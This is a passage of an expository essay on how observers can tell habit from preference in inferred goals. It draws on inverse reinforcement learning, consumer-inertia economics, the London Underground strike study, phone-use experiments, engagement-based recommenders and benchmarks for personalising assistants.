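The adapted method could separate the two systems because they discounted the future differently. The craving had more influence than the diet near the donut and less farther away, so agents behaved differently at different distances. If both systems had discounted at the same rate, the single reward function r₂ + ψr₁ would have fit every trip on the grid, and two systems could not have been detected from any amount of data.

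The commuter's drives alone don't show whether habit or preference explains the route. Suppose the shortcut is better by 3 units, but habit adds 6 units to the old route. The old route then comes out ahead by 3, as it would for a commuter with no habit who preferred it by 3 units. The commuter chooses at the same lights every evening, so distance doesn't help separate the two explanations. An observer needs something else that changes the habit's contribution but not the preference, and the commuter's past choices are an obvious candidate.

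### A bonus for the last choice

Economists use past choices in this way to study why shoppers keep buying the same brand. In a common model, the value of an option is:

lasting preference + bonus if it was the last choice + noise

The model also includes terms for price and other features. The bonus represents state dependence, which is the effect that choosing an option has on choosing it again, apart from any lasting preference for it.

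The economist James Heckman explained around 1981 why this bonus is hard to measure. People who were unemployed last year are more likely than others to be unemployed this year. Unemployment itself may have hurt their chances of finding work, for instance by putting employers off. Or they may have been at greater risk all along, in which case last year's unemployment only helps identify who was already at risk. Heckman called the second pattern spurious state dependence.

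Suppose a shop sells two brands of margarine, A and B, at the same price. In one town, half the shoppers prefer A and buy it 80% of the time, while the other half prefer B and buy A only 20% of the time. Past purchases have no effect on what they buy. In another town, everyone likes the brands equally, but having just bought a brand raises the chance of buying it again to 68%. In both towns, each brand has half the market and 68% of purchases repeat the previous one. An economist who looked only at pairs of consecutive purchases could not tell the towns apart.

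A third purchase separates them, as the table shows.

| Last two purchases, in order | Chance of A next if only tastes differ | Chance of A next if only the last purchase matters |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 76% | 68% |
| B, A | 50% | 68% |
| A, B | 50% | 32% |
| B, B | 24% | 32% |

If shoppers differ only in their tastes, the order of their earlier purchases is irrelevant, because buying A and then B is the same evidence about a shopper's tastes as buying B and then A. The order matters if the last purchase affects the next one. Shoppers presumably differ in their tastes and are also affected by what they bought last, so economists estimate both at once.

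Order can also matter because tastes change temporarily. A shopper on a diet may buy a low-fat brand for two months and then go back to the usual one. These purchases cluster in time, although none of them caused the next. Past discounts help distinguish a temporary taste from a real bonus. If a discount led someone to try brand B last month, a real bonus would make them somewhat more likely to buy B this month at full price. Under a temporary taste, last month's discount would have no effect on this month's choice.

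In an unbroken run of old-route drives, as in a record containing only purchases of brand A, the last choice is always the same, so only the sum of the lasting preference and the habit bonus affects the next choice. A preference of 3 units for the shortcut with a bonus of 6 predicts that the commuter will take the old route 95% of the time, and so does a preference of 3 units for the old route with no bonus.

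A road closure that forced the commuter onto the shortcut for one evening would distinguish habit from preference. In the model, the bonus would move to the shortcut, so the habitual commuter would almost never return to the old route. The commuter who liked the old street would return to it 95% of the time.

But a habit built over years is unlikely to disappear in one evening. Suppose the bonus instead depends on habit strength, which moves a tenth of the way toward the latest choice each evening. The habitual commuter would then return to the old route with probability 86% after one evening on the shortcut, and 44% after three. How much an observer can learn from the closure therefore depends on how quickly the habit fades.

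### Groceries and health plans

In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) looked for a genuine bonus in purchases of packaged consumer goods. Earlier research had found that the estimated bonus shrank when economists described differences in taste more accurately, so part of it had been spurious. Dubé and colleagues therefore allowed tastes to vary very flexibly between households. They still found that buying a brand made a household more likely to buy it again, and temporary changes in taste did not explain the effect.

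Dubé and colleagues then compared three explanations for the bonus. Under loyalty, buying or consuming a product changes the shopper's preference for it. Under search, shoppers stay with a brand because finding out about others takes effort. Under learning, they stay because they are unsure what untried brands are like. The researchers found that the data fitted loyalty but not search or learning.

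Loyalty in this sense covers two cases that someone inferring goals would want to distinguish. One shopper may have come to enjoy the brand they know, much as Allport's musician came to love the instrument. Another may reach for the familiar tub without thinking and be just as happy with a different one. Both become more likely to repeat a purchase, and neither is searching or learning. The estimated bonus separates the effect of past choices from lasting taste, but it doesn't show whether that effect is itself a preference.

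The size of the bonus is also easy to get wrong, because a shopper's first recorded purchase already depends on earlier purchases that nobody recorded. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) found in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that common ways of handling this missing history can bias the estimate even when the record is fairly long, and that the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

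They solve this by estimating each household's unseen starting point along with the other unknowns. To do so, they assume that prices and purchases have settled into a stable pattern, which is plausible for established grocery products but would be a poor assumption for commuters just after a shortcut opens, since their choices have not yet adjusted.

Benjamin Handel avoided Heckman's problem in a different way in a 2013 study of health insurance, which Handel summarizes in LSE's *nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). The premium for an employer's comprehensive plan went up. Employees who had joined the year before could keep their existing plan, which for many was the comprehensive one, by doing nothing. Employees who joined in the year of the increase had no existing plan. The two groups, each of about 1,500 people, were almost identical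 demographically.

The newest employees were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance. Similar people hired a year earlier had probably stayed in the plans they already had. An observer who took every plan as a sign of what its holder wanted would have to conclude instead that the earlier group cared far more about comprehensive insurance. The comparison is convincing because the economist only has to assume that the two groups had similar tastes on average, not model each person's tastes correctly.

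Handel also fitted a model that included employees' health risks, their dislike of financial risk and their inertia, and estimated that inertia cost them an average of $2,032 a year. This estimate depends more on modeling assumptions than the comparison between the groups does, but *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* also finds a large effect in California's public insurance exchange, with estimated inertia costs equal to 44% of the average premium.

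Inertia in health insurance is probably not habit in the strict sense. People choose a plan only once a year, too rarely to form a habit, and staying in one requires no action. They may not notice that premiums have changed, or may dread the paperwork. If they dreaded it enough, they would prefer to stay, and the $2,032 would not be a loss. But few people would pay that much to avoid paperwork, so it probably explains only part of the inertia. These studies show that past choices can have large effects that look like preferences, but they do not measure how much of daily behavior is due to habit.

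### When a fading habit looks like a changing goal

Another way to make the model more flexible is to let the reward function change over time. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps":

reward in place s at time t = Σₖ (weight of map k at time t) × (value of place s on map k)

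One map might assign a high value to a water spout, and another to the animal's home. The method estimates the maps and their weights from an animal's movements, assuming that each weight drifts slowly.

The researchers applied it to mice that had moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. For ten thirsty mice, the method found a water map and a home map. The weight on water started high when a mouse entered the labyrinth, then decreased, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding than water. For ten other mice, which had free access to water outside the labyrinth and no spout inside it, the method found a home map and an "explore" map that drew the mouse away from the entrance. In both groups, changing rewards predicted held-out runs much better than fixed rewards did.

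A thirsty mouse that runs to the water spout and then home may well want water first and then want to go home, but it would move the same way if it had learned the trip as a single routine. Ashwood and colleagues were not studying learning, and they selected runs that resembled one another, which excluded roughly the first 25 runs of each thirsty mouse. Their data therefore came from practiced animals making similar trips, the conditions in which a routine is most likely. Their model has no habit term, so it would have to describe any such routine as a sequence of goals.

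The same thing would happen with a commuter whose habit faded. Suppose the commuter prefers the shortcut by 3 units throughout, while the habit's bonus for the old route falls from 6 units to 3 and then to 0. The share of drives on the old route falls from 95% to 50% and then to 5%. A model with changing rewards and no habit would infer that the commuter first preferred the old route by 3 units, then became indifferent, and finally preferred the shortcut by 3 units. It would predict the commuter's choices very well at every stage but infer the correct preference only at the end.

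Rewards can also depend on an agent's history. This is right for some goals, since a mouse that has just drunk wants water less. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 economic theory of rational addiction, past use of a drug makes a person want more of it now. But if the reward for an action can depend on how often the agent has performed it, the reward function can also represent a habit as a desire to repeat oneself. The observer then has a good description of the behavior, but the habit counts as a preference only because the observer gave it a term in the reward function.

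### The same behavior fits many goals

That choice is an example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the agent's biases and habits. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both parts from it.

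They prove that this cannot be done from behavior alone. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior. The commuter's drives would fit all of these pairs:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Wants to get home quickly | Plans well but has a habit of taking the old route |
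| Likes the old street | Plans well |
| Wants nothing at all | Makes a fixed series of turns |
| Gets a reward for each turn actually made | Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward |
| Wants to get home as late as possible | The first planner in reverse, which treats every reward as a penalty |

Watching the commuter in more situations does not remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, including any devaluation test. Giving a rating is also behavior, so even the moviegoers' low ratings of stale popcorn are evidence that they ate it from habit only if one assumes that ratings reflect what people want.

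The ambiguity could lead a system that acts on someone's behalf to serve that person badly. Regret is how much less reward the chosen course of action brings than the best one would have. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a reward function and a planner, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short instruction to run the planner on the reward function reproduces the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The pair with no preferences is barely more complex than the behavior, since its planner is a fixed list of what to do and its reward is always zero. The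 pair that rewards each action taken is nearly as short, so both are close to the simplest pair possible.

A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full model of those people would have to include the size of this effect for each kind of goods, just as a full model of the commuter would have to include the strength of the habit and the situations that trigger it. Choosing the simplest pair also does not reliably separate a reward function from its exact opposite, since reversing both the reward function and the planner adds only a few symbols.

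The low complexity of the absurd pairs follows mathematically, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. However, the claim that realistic pairs are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

### Replies to the impossibility argument

Most of the table's pairs are absurd, but excluding them by assumption does not settle whether the commuter acts from habit or preference. An observer could require that the planner serve the reward function better than chance, which rules out the commuter who wants nothing and the one who wants to be late. The observer could also require that rewards attach to places and results instead of individual turns. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements "normative assumptions" and recommend finding the smallest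 sufficient set. But the first two rows of the table satisfy both requirements.

A second reply is that people judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from behavior alone, and that the agreement is incomplete. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behavior. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing arguments. Shared assumptions can also be wrong, as the coffee drinkers' explanations were.

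The theorem concerns only behavior, so an observer could also look inside the agent. When Manusky and colleagues quieted the dorsolateral striatum, overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation again. The natural interpretation is that a habit had been masking an intact preference. It could also be that the mice had valued pressing for itself and the drug removed this value. But that account needs a separate desire that happens to depend on the brain region associated with habits, so most researchers would reasonably prefer the habit explanation. Interpreting such evidence still requires assumptions, but they are much easier to accept.

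The observer might instead learn about the planner in situations where the goal is already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this for false beliefs about how actions work. They watch someone perform tasks with known goals, estimate what that person thinks each action will do, and use the estimate to infer goals in new tasks. When 12 people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft, the estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. A program that used these beliefs to infer where players were trying to go could then help them get there.

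Reddy and colleagues found that several sets of beliefs often fitted the observed actions equally well, even when the goals were known. Data from only one task fitted a person who believed that every action led straight to the goal. Adding more tasks helped, as did assuming that people's beliefs were fairly close to reality. The method can in principle work without known goals, but in practice not knowing them usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn.

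To apply a similar method to habits, an observer might ask commuters to get home as fast as possible and count how often they still turned onto the old street. The observer would have to assume that the commuters had accepted the goal and that the request had not made them unusually attentive. A person's driving habits might also reveal little about their habits in the kitchen, whereas beliefs about how a spacecraft responds are easier to carry over from one task to another.

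An observer may therefore still be able to tell a habit from a preference, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that doing so requires an assumption that does not come from the observed behavior. If we infer from a model with a habit term that a commuter wants to get home quickly, our conclusion depends partly on what the modeler chose to count as habit.

### Which modeling errors are harmless

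In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) derive which errors several standard models can tolerate. They call an error harmless if, with unlimited data, the same behavior is optimal under the inferred reward function as under the true one.

By this standard, the usual model of noisy choice tolerates many errors, while a model that assumes perfectly optimal choice tolerates none. With the noisy model, the observer can be wrong about the amount of noise, and even its general form, as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other in every situation.

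Only a weak habit can meet this condition. Suppose again that the commuter prefers the shortcut by 3 units. If the habit adds 2 units to the old route, the commuter takes the old route about 27% of the time. An observer who ignored the habit would infer a preference of only 1 unit for the shortcut, but would still rank the routes correctly. If the habit adds 6 units, the commuter takes the old route 95% of the time, and the observer would conclude that the old route is better.

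Skalse and Abate also apply a stricter standard that requires the inferred reward function to correctly rank all possible ways of behaving. Under this standard, the noisy-choice model is robust only to errors in the amount of noise, so even a weak habit can make the ranking wrong. Suppose the city introduces a 2-unit toll on the shortcut. The observer who inferred a preference of 1 unit would expect the commuter to refuse to pay it, but the toll is worth paying for a commuter who prefers the shortcut by 3 units.

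A wrong discount rate, or a wrong account of what each action leads to, can also lead to wrong inferences under nearly any model of behavior. These results show only that the inference can fail for some reward functions. Skalse and Abate found the result for discount rates surprising, because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. They expect a nearly correct rate to give nearly correct answers, though they did not prove it. Peysakhovich avoided this error by giving every method the true discount rates, which an observer of real people would not have.

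A habit term adds parameters that an observer can get wrong, such as how fast the habit fades. Suppose an observer gives the commuter a 5% chance of liking the old street and otherwise assumes a habit that depends only on the last choice. A road closure forces the commuter to take the shortcut one evening, and the next day the commuter returns to the old route. Under the observer's assumption, a habitual commuter would almost never do this, so the observer's estimate that the commuter likes the old street jumps from 5% to over 99%. But a commuter with a slowly fading habit would go back 86% of the time, so the observer has still mistaken habit for liking, despite including a habit term.

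## Observations that tell a habit from a preference

A researcher can estimate the strength of a habit only if the data include occasions on which habit and preference would lead to different actions. The researcher can wait for an occasion like this, such as a strike or a house move, or create one by changing what an action is worth, paying people to stop, or asking them what they would choose.

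### Changing what the outcome is worth

An experimenter can devalue an outcome to test whether the agent would still act if the result were worth less. A change in behavior is easier to interpret than the lack of one. Suppose a colleague suspects that the commuter takes the old street because of a bakery there. If the bakery closes and the commuter switches to the shortcut, the colleague was probably right. If the commuter keeps driving past the empty shop, the drive may be a habit, or the commuter may like the trees on that street.

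The observer also has to check that the outcome's value changed for the person being observed. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues devalued one of two treasures, the people who adjusted their behavior least rated that treasure about 1.3 standard deviations higher than the others did. The two groups liked the other treasure about equally. Some of the apparently habitual people had probably misunderstood the warning about the devaluation.

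A simple check is to subtract each person's liking for the devalued outcome from their liking for the unchanged one. A difference near zero means the devaluation failed for that person. Comparing both outcomes also helps detect a devaluation that was too broad, since a large snack can reduce appetite for all foods.

It is harder to decide when to ask for ratings. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues collected theirs before the test, which may have reminded people of the change and helped them override a habit. People who give ratings afterwards may adjust them to match what they just did. An experimenter could ask half the participants before the test and half after it to see whether the order matters.

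### The London Underground strike

A disruption, such as a road closure, blocks the usual action without changing what its outcome is worth. Someone who prefers their usual route, and knows the alternatives, should return to it when it reopens. Someone who took it from habit might also return, or might discover a better route during the closure and keep using it.

Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied London commuters after an Underground strike on February 5 and 6, 2014. According to the 2015 working-paper version, 171 of the 270 stations closed for at least part of the strike, and all were open again on February 7. The researchers used Transport for London's journey records from January 19 to February 15, which included a number for each travel card, to follow individuals. They selected 18,113 people who had traveled in the morning rush hour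 on every working day outside the strike and on at least one strike day.

For each person, the researchers found the most common pair of entry and exit stations before the strike. They then compared people who departed from this journey during the strike with people who did not. Both groups might have drifted away from their usual journeys anyway, so the researchers compared how much each group changed. The chance of making the usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more among those who had departed from it during the strike.

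A narrower comparison covers 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. On February 14, a week after service resumed, the share making a different journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among people who had departed from their routine during the strike than among those who had not. *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), the researchers' summary, reports that around one in 20 stuck with their new routes.

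That figure depends on how the researchers decided whom the strike had affected. Some people who changed their journey that week may have done so for other reasons, and they may be more willing to change in general. When the researchers instead defined the affected group as people whose usual entry or exit station had closed, the difference was 2.6 points. This definition avoids self-selection, but it wrongly treats commuters as unaffected if only the station where they changed trains had closed.

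The commuters who returned are hard to classify. Many probably had the best route already, but two days may be too short to break a habit. In the earlier example of a slowly fading habit, a commuter who preferred the new route by 3 units would still have about a 67% chance of returning to the old one on the first day after a two-day closure.

### Habit or lack of information

The commuters who switched had evidently not been using the route they liked best. They may have used the old one from habit, or they may not have known of a better one. Larcom and colleagues favor lack of information, partly because the Underground map shows how lines connect but distorts distances. Affected commuters were generally more likely to change their journey if the map was more distorted around their stations. Those who used slower lines also seemed more likely to change, though this evidence came from a smaller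 group. Habit alone would not explain either pattern.

The evidence from the map is only suggestive. With the researchers' preferred method of identifying affected commuters, distortion had a clear effect at the station where people began their journey but not at the one where they left the train. Distortion also increases with distance from central London, so commuters in the most distorted areas may have differed in other ways.

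Lack of information also doesn't fully explain why commuters kept to slower routes, because anyone could have tried another route on any morning. After the strike, affected commuters saved an average of about 20 seconds on journeys that averaged 32 minutes. Most of them did not switch routes, so if the whole saving came from the one in 20 who did, each of those commuters saved six or seven minutes. The researchers estimate that avoiding a one-day trial of a new route would have made sense only if the trial cost a commuter more than £380. The estimate is rough, but the true cost is surely far lower.

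Larcom and colleagues conclude that people experiment too little, perhaps because they underestimate the alternatives. Habit could have the same effect, since someone who boards the usual train without thinking doesn't consider other trains. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn their tastes from what they consume. In this model, some patterns of consumption reveal a person's preferences, while others preserve mistaken beliefs or prevent learning altogether. Habit may therefore keep people from learning about the alternatives, which may in turn help the habit persist.

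The strike could not show whether commuters had kept to slower routes out of habit or ignorance, because it interrupted their routine and gave them information at the same time. A better test would describe the faster route to some commuters and make others travel on it for a few days. If the description changed as many journeys as the forced travel did, ignorance would be the main explanation. If people believed the description but kept to their old route until they had to leave it, habit would be more likely.

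### After moving house

A house move can permanently remove the cues for a habit. Psychologists call the resulting opportunity for change "habit discontinuity". Actions that depended on the old setting should become less common, and people should act more on their current intentions. A preference should survive the move if the person can still satisfy it.

In *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits*, Wood, Tam and Witt (2005) followed students who transferred to a new university. Their habits of exercising, reading newspapers and watching television continued only when aspects of the setting stayed the same, such as whether they read the paper with other people. In some cases, students whose setting had changed acted more on their intentions.

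*Context change and travel mode choice* (Verplanken et al., 2008) surveyed 433 university employees. Among people concerned about the environment, those who had recently moved drove to work less often than those who had not. This fits the idea that the others kept driving from habit despite their concern. But people choose where to live, and someone who wants to drive less may look for a home near a bus route. A move also changes distances and costs, so a person may stop going to a favorite café only because it is now an hour away.

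### Paying people to use their phones less

A temporary payment can show whether past behavior affects present behavior. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomized experiment on phone use that included such a payment. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random quarter of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time over three weeks.

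While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than people without the offer, a reduction of 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the group still used them 19 minutes a day less, and in the next three weeks 12 minutes less. If the payments had only made phone use temporarily more costly, the difference should have disappeared when they ended. The difference persisted, which is evidence of what economists call habit formation, in which using something now increases demand for it later.

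This sense of habit is broader than the psychological one. After three weeks of using Instagram less, someone may feel less impulse to open it, like it less, or have found a better way to spend the evening. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott and colleagues note that habit formation need not make people worse off, since it may reflect learning or an investment that benefits them.

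### Letting people limit themselves

A self-control problem, by contrast, means that a person uses more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. To measure this, the researchers let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not immediately override them. Nobody received a reward for using the feature, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept doing so into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

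A person who already used the apps exactly as much as they wanted would have little reason to pay for a limit, even if their use was highly habitual. The two tests therefore measure different things, as the table shows.

| Habit formation | Self-control problem | After a temporary payment ends | When offered limits on future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Use returns at once to its old level | The person has no reason to set one |
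| Yes | No | Use stays lower for a time | The person has no reason to set one |
| No | Yes | Use returns at once to its old level | The person may set one, if aware of the problem |
| Yes | Yes | Use stays lower for a time | The person may set one, if aware of the problem |

Allcott and colleagues also keep the two apart in their model. Past use builds up a "habit stock", which makes further use more appealing:

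next period's habit stock = ρ × (this period's habit stock + this period's use)

The parameter ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) sets how much of the stock carries over, and γ represents temptation. At the moment of choice, the person acts as if each unit of use were worth γ more than it seemed in advance.

To find how much use self-control problems cause, the researchers set γ to zero and left habit formation in place. Predicted use fell by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. Without habit formation, a conservative estimate would be only 22 minutes, the amount people saved by using limits. Habit formation makes the effect larger because giving in to temptation today raises demand tomorrow.

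The 31% is therefore not the share of phone use that is habitual. A person with no self-control problem could still have a large habit stock, and much of the remaining 69% could depend on past use. Participants also vary widely around this average. The 2026 brief estimates that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

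The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and on a sample of volunteers studied early in the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults increased the estimated effect. Short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the figure may not describe current use.

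Calling the extra time a problem also assumes that the choice made in advance better reflects what the person wants, much as Peysakhovich assumed about the dieter. The effects on well-being only modestly support this assumption. The payments raised self-reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.04.

### Speed, distraction and later endorsement

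Speed alone is a poor test of habit. Habitual responses are often fast, but so is a person's choice between a food they love and one they hate. Giving the same person more time is more informative. If they then choose differently, the fast response was probably not what they wanted, as in the experiments where people under time pressure pressed a key that was no longer correct. If they make the same choice, it could reflect a preference or a habit that happens to agree with one.

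Distraction should likewise make a habit more likely to override a conflicting preference. A commuter who takes the shortcut when alert but the old street when thinking about work probably prefers the shortcut. But a distracted person may also forget a route they have only just learned, so an observer should check that the commuter knows the shortcut well before attributing the difference to habit.

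Asking people afterwards whether they endorse a choice provides better evidence about preference than about habit. A commuter may take the old street without thinking and still be glad afterwards. Regret is ambiguous too, because it may come from something the person could not have known, such as a traffic jam. People may also approve of a choice because they have just invented a reason for it.

Allcott and colleagues reduced some of this ambiguity by comparing people's actual use with how much they said they would ideally have used their phones, and with their predictions of their future use of the six apps. About 42% wanted no change in their phone use, while about 40% wanted to reduce it by more than 20%. People who had received neither the payment nor the limits used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted. Someone whose use exceeds their ideal but matches their prediction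 is aware of the problem, while someone whose use exceeds both is at least partly unaware of it.

### Why engagement can rise while users are worse off

Many online platforms choose what to show people based on engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how this can harm users even if the platform is trying to make them happy. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

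In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, the user remains interested in seeing more with probability q. While the interest lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes could have been worth W elsewhere. Each item also has a probability p of drawing the user on to the next by impulse, whether or not they are still interested. For a user who visits the platform:

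expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the user is interested, and the second covers the time afterward, when only impulse keeps them there. A user who expects a negative net benefit stays away. Suppose q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to stop viewing.

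| Probability of an impulse to continue (p) | Items viewed | Items viewed after interest has ended | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.833 (5/6) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the benefit to the user falls to zero, and if the platform raises p any further, the user suddenly leaves. But engagement can also double because the content is more interesting. If the platform keeps p at zero and improves the content enough to raise q to 0.9, the user again views 10 items, and the net benefit rises to 10. The length of a visit cannot distinguish the two cases.

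Kleinberg and colleagues leave out the effect of past use on later use, so the impulse in their model is not a learned habit. They also assume that people decide thoughtfully whether to visit the platform at all. A habit could undermine that assumption. In the phone experiment, more than 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones immediately on waking. If some of them open an app without deciding to, they may keep visiting even when the visits make them worse off, and the platform would lose the warning it gets when people leave.

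Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to learn more than engagement data can show. A platform could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. In the third row of the table, a user who wanted five items viewed nine, and the four extra items would imply a p of 0.8. The platform could also insert a break. If many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there. Or it could turn on autoplay and see which content gains the most viewing time. If celebrity gossip gains far more than science videos, a larger share of the gossip viewing is probably impulsive.

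These tests still require an assumption about what the design change does. For example, a break might drive away interested users who find it annoying. Surveys avoid that problem but produce far less data, so Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using surveys to decide how much to trust engagement for a particular kind of content.

A platform might be able to correct the problem without losing much engagement. In a model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a method that took users' benefit into account came close to the best possible result for both benefit and engagement. Disruption may also help correct a recommender's mistakes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an intervention made the system take in fresh data, which allowed it to correct errors in its estimates of users' preferences. The strike similarly gave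 London's commuters information that their routines had not provided.

### Assistants that learn from routines

Personal assistants face the problem more directly, because they may act on what they infer. *PersonalAlign* (2026) describes an assistant that decides when to make unprompted suggestions by considering how often and how consistently a user does something, and whether they do it in similar circumstances. These are good signs of a routine, but they do not show that the user still wants it.

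*Deep Personalization* (2026) gives a desktop assistant the rule "Do not treat a recurring application, domain, or task as a preference." But people also repeat what they like, so the assistant still needs other evidence to tell when a repeated action reflects a preference.

Recent tests suggest that assistants struggle with even the easier parts of this task. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains histories for 114 simulated users, with 37,152 sessions and 3,328 multiple-choice questions about food, finance, software and travel. To answer correctly, an assistant has to recognize a user's usual choice, when it applies, and whether it is out of date. It also has to avoid treating its own suggestions as choices the user has accepted.

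Random guessing would score 25%. The best of eight memory methods averaged 33.6%, while giving the model a compressed version of the history scored 42%. The best memory method scored 54.6% on travel but only 28.3% on finance. Two human reviewers who saw the relevant evidence agreed on at least 92.8% of the answers they both considered valid in each subject, so the questions were not hopelessly ambiguous. But the reviewers did not have to find that evidence in a long history, and the tests covered only a few language models, none of them among the strongest available.

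Zhang and colleagues use "habit" for a usual choice that the user endorses, so their test does not include habits the user would rather not have. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing such habits by adding misleading actions to its users' histories. These searches, clicks and purchases look like any others but reveal little about what the user wants, or even suggest the wrong preference.

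*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants ask questions when necessary and avoid unnecessary ones. Seven AI models were given 130 tasks on a simulated phone, along with a record of 3,051 past events for one invented user. If the user asks for a table at "my usual restaurant", the assistant can find the restaurant in the record but has to ask how many people are coming. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details it could learn only from the user. Telling models to ask more raised their success rate but also led to more unnecessary questions.

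For most details an assistant could infer, the test's correct answer is the user's most common past choice, so an assistant could score well by assuming that people always want what they usually do. Ten tasks were harder because the user's recent choices differed from the older pattern, such as when a user who had mostly chosen window seats had lately been choosing aisle seats. Even in these tasks, the user's behavior had already changed, whereas a habit is harder to detect because the behavior can stay the same after the preference changes.

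Robots that help with daily routines have a similar limitation. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) finds that robots that infer goals tend to ignore habits, so they cannot anticipate someone's coffee at eight in the morning. Robots that predict the next action can anticipate it, but they discard information about why the person acts. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns a person's routine at a desk. When the routine changed, the robot needed only one memory update to adjust.

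A system that learns from changes in behavior would have nothing to learn from a commuter who would welcome a shortcut but never takes it. An assistant that plans the drive home could instead mention that the shortcut saves ten minutes and ask whether the commuter would like to try it for a week. If the commuter tries it and goes back to the old route, a preference for the old route becomes more likely, although a strong habit could have the same effect. The assistant could then ask whether the commuter missed anything about the old route.
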